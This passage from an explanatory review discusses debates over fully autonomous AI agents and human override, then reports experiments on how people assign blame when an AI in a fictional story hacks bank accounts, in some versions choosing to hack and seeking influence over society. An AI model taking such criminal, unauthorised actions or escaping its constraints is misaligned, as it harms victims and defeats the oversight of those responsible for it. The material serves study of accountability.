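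This is a reasoned assessment, not a measurement of how often agents cause harm at each level. The definition of full autonomy is also inconsistent. The table of levels requires only that a model create and execute new code, which ordinary coding agents do every day, but elsewhere the definition adds that the code must go beyond predefined constraints. A coding agent working inside a sealed copy of some software is therefore fully autonomous by the table but not by the stricter definition. The argument is much more convincing against agents that can escape their constraints than against every agent that runs its own code.

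Chai and Railton point out that a driverless car has no time to consult anyone when it has to avoid an accident. Their example shows that more human control over each action isn't always safer. It doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, because a car can brake by itself without writing new code. People could correct the false alarm because they had time to compare the warnings. When there is no time, they can exercise control only beforehand, by deciding where the car may drive and how it should respond to danger.

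Mitchell and colleagues could accept this. They ask for reliable override systems and clear boundaries on what agents may do, but don't insist that people approve every action. Their case is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible and a person has time to prevent it, as with a missile launch.

### Whom people hold responsible

The more an AI system does by itself, the less obvious it is who should answer for the results. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how people judge this. English speakers from the United Kingdom and the United States read a story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated the person and the AI system from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could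 have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each one.

In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI system to make money and that the system had decided to do so by hacking accounts. On average, they rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses. The second experiment varied who had made the decisions. Its exact sample size is uncertain because the paper reports recruiting 159 people but lists 162 in its final groups.

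| AI's autonomy | Who chose the goal? | Who chose hacking? | Causality: AI | Causality: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | User | User | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | User | AI | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High | AI | AI | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The AI carried out the hacking in every version, but participants held it more responsible when it had also chosen to hack. Whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference, even though its goal in the high-autonomy version was to get money to gain influence over society. Participants' judgments therefore didn't follow the finer distinctions in a scale of autonomy.

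The user's behaviour changed along with the AI's autonomy, so autonomy alone doesn't explain the effect. In the low-autonomy version the user ordered a crime, while in the medium-autonomy version the user made an innocent request. People would blame the first user more, whatever they thought about the AI.

A third experiment, with 160 people, swapped the roles so that an AI told a person to hack the accounts. Participants rated the AI at about 56 for causing the losses, compared with 82 for a human who had given an AI the same order. Their blame ratings were 87 for a person who followed the order and 47 for an AI that did. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse, which would explain why the human got higher ratings whether giving the order or following it.

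The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, who had either ignored worrying safety tests or failed to run them. Participants considered the developer highly responsible in both cases. Mentioning the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had made an innocent request, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the medium-autonomy version, participants rated the tool at 78 for causality and the model at 69. Participants may have given acting more weight than planning, but the tool was also closer to the losses in the chain of events. The user's rating fell to 25, half what it was when the story described a single AI system. The user made the same request in both versions, so how a company describes its product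 could affect how much responsibility people assign to its customers.

These judgments concern one fictional crime, and people might respond differently to real losses. What people think may also differ from what the law requires. According to a Governance Institute of Australia white paper, reported in IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence*, an AI agent is not a new legal entity, and the organisation that uses it remains responsible for its actions. Australian courts have yet to test how liability works in such cases.

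Assigning responsibility also has little practical effect if nobody can find out whose agent caused the harm. AI Frontiers proposes giving agents IDs that link their actions to a registered record of their principal, so that investigators can trace an incident to a legally accountable person or organisation.
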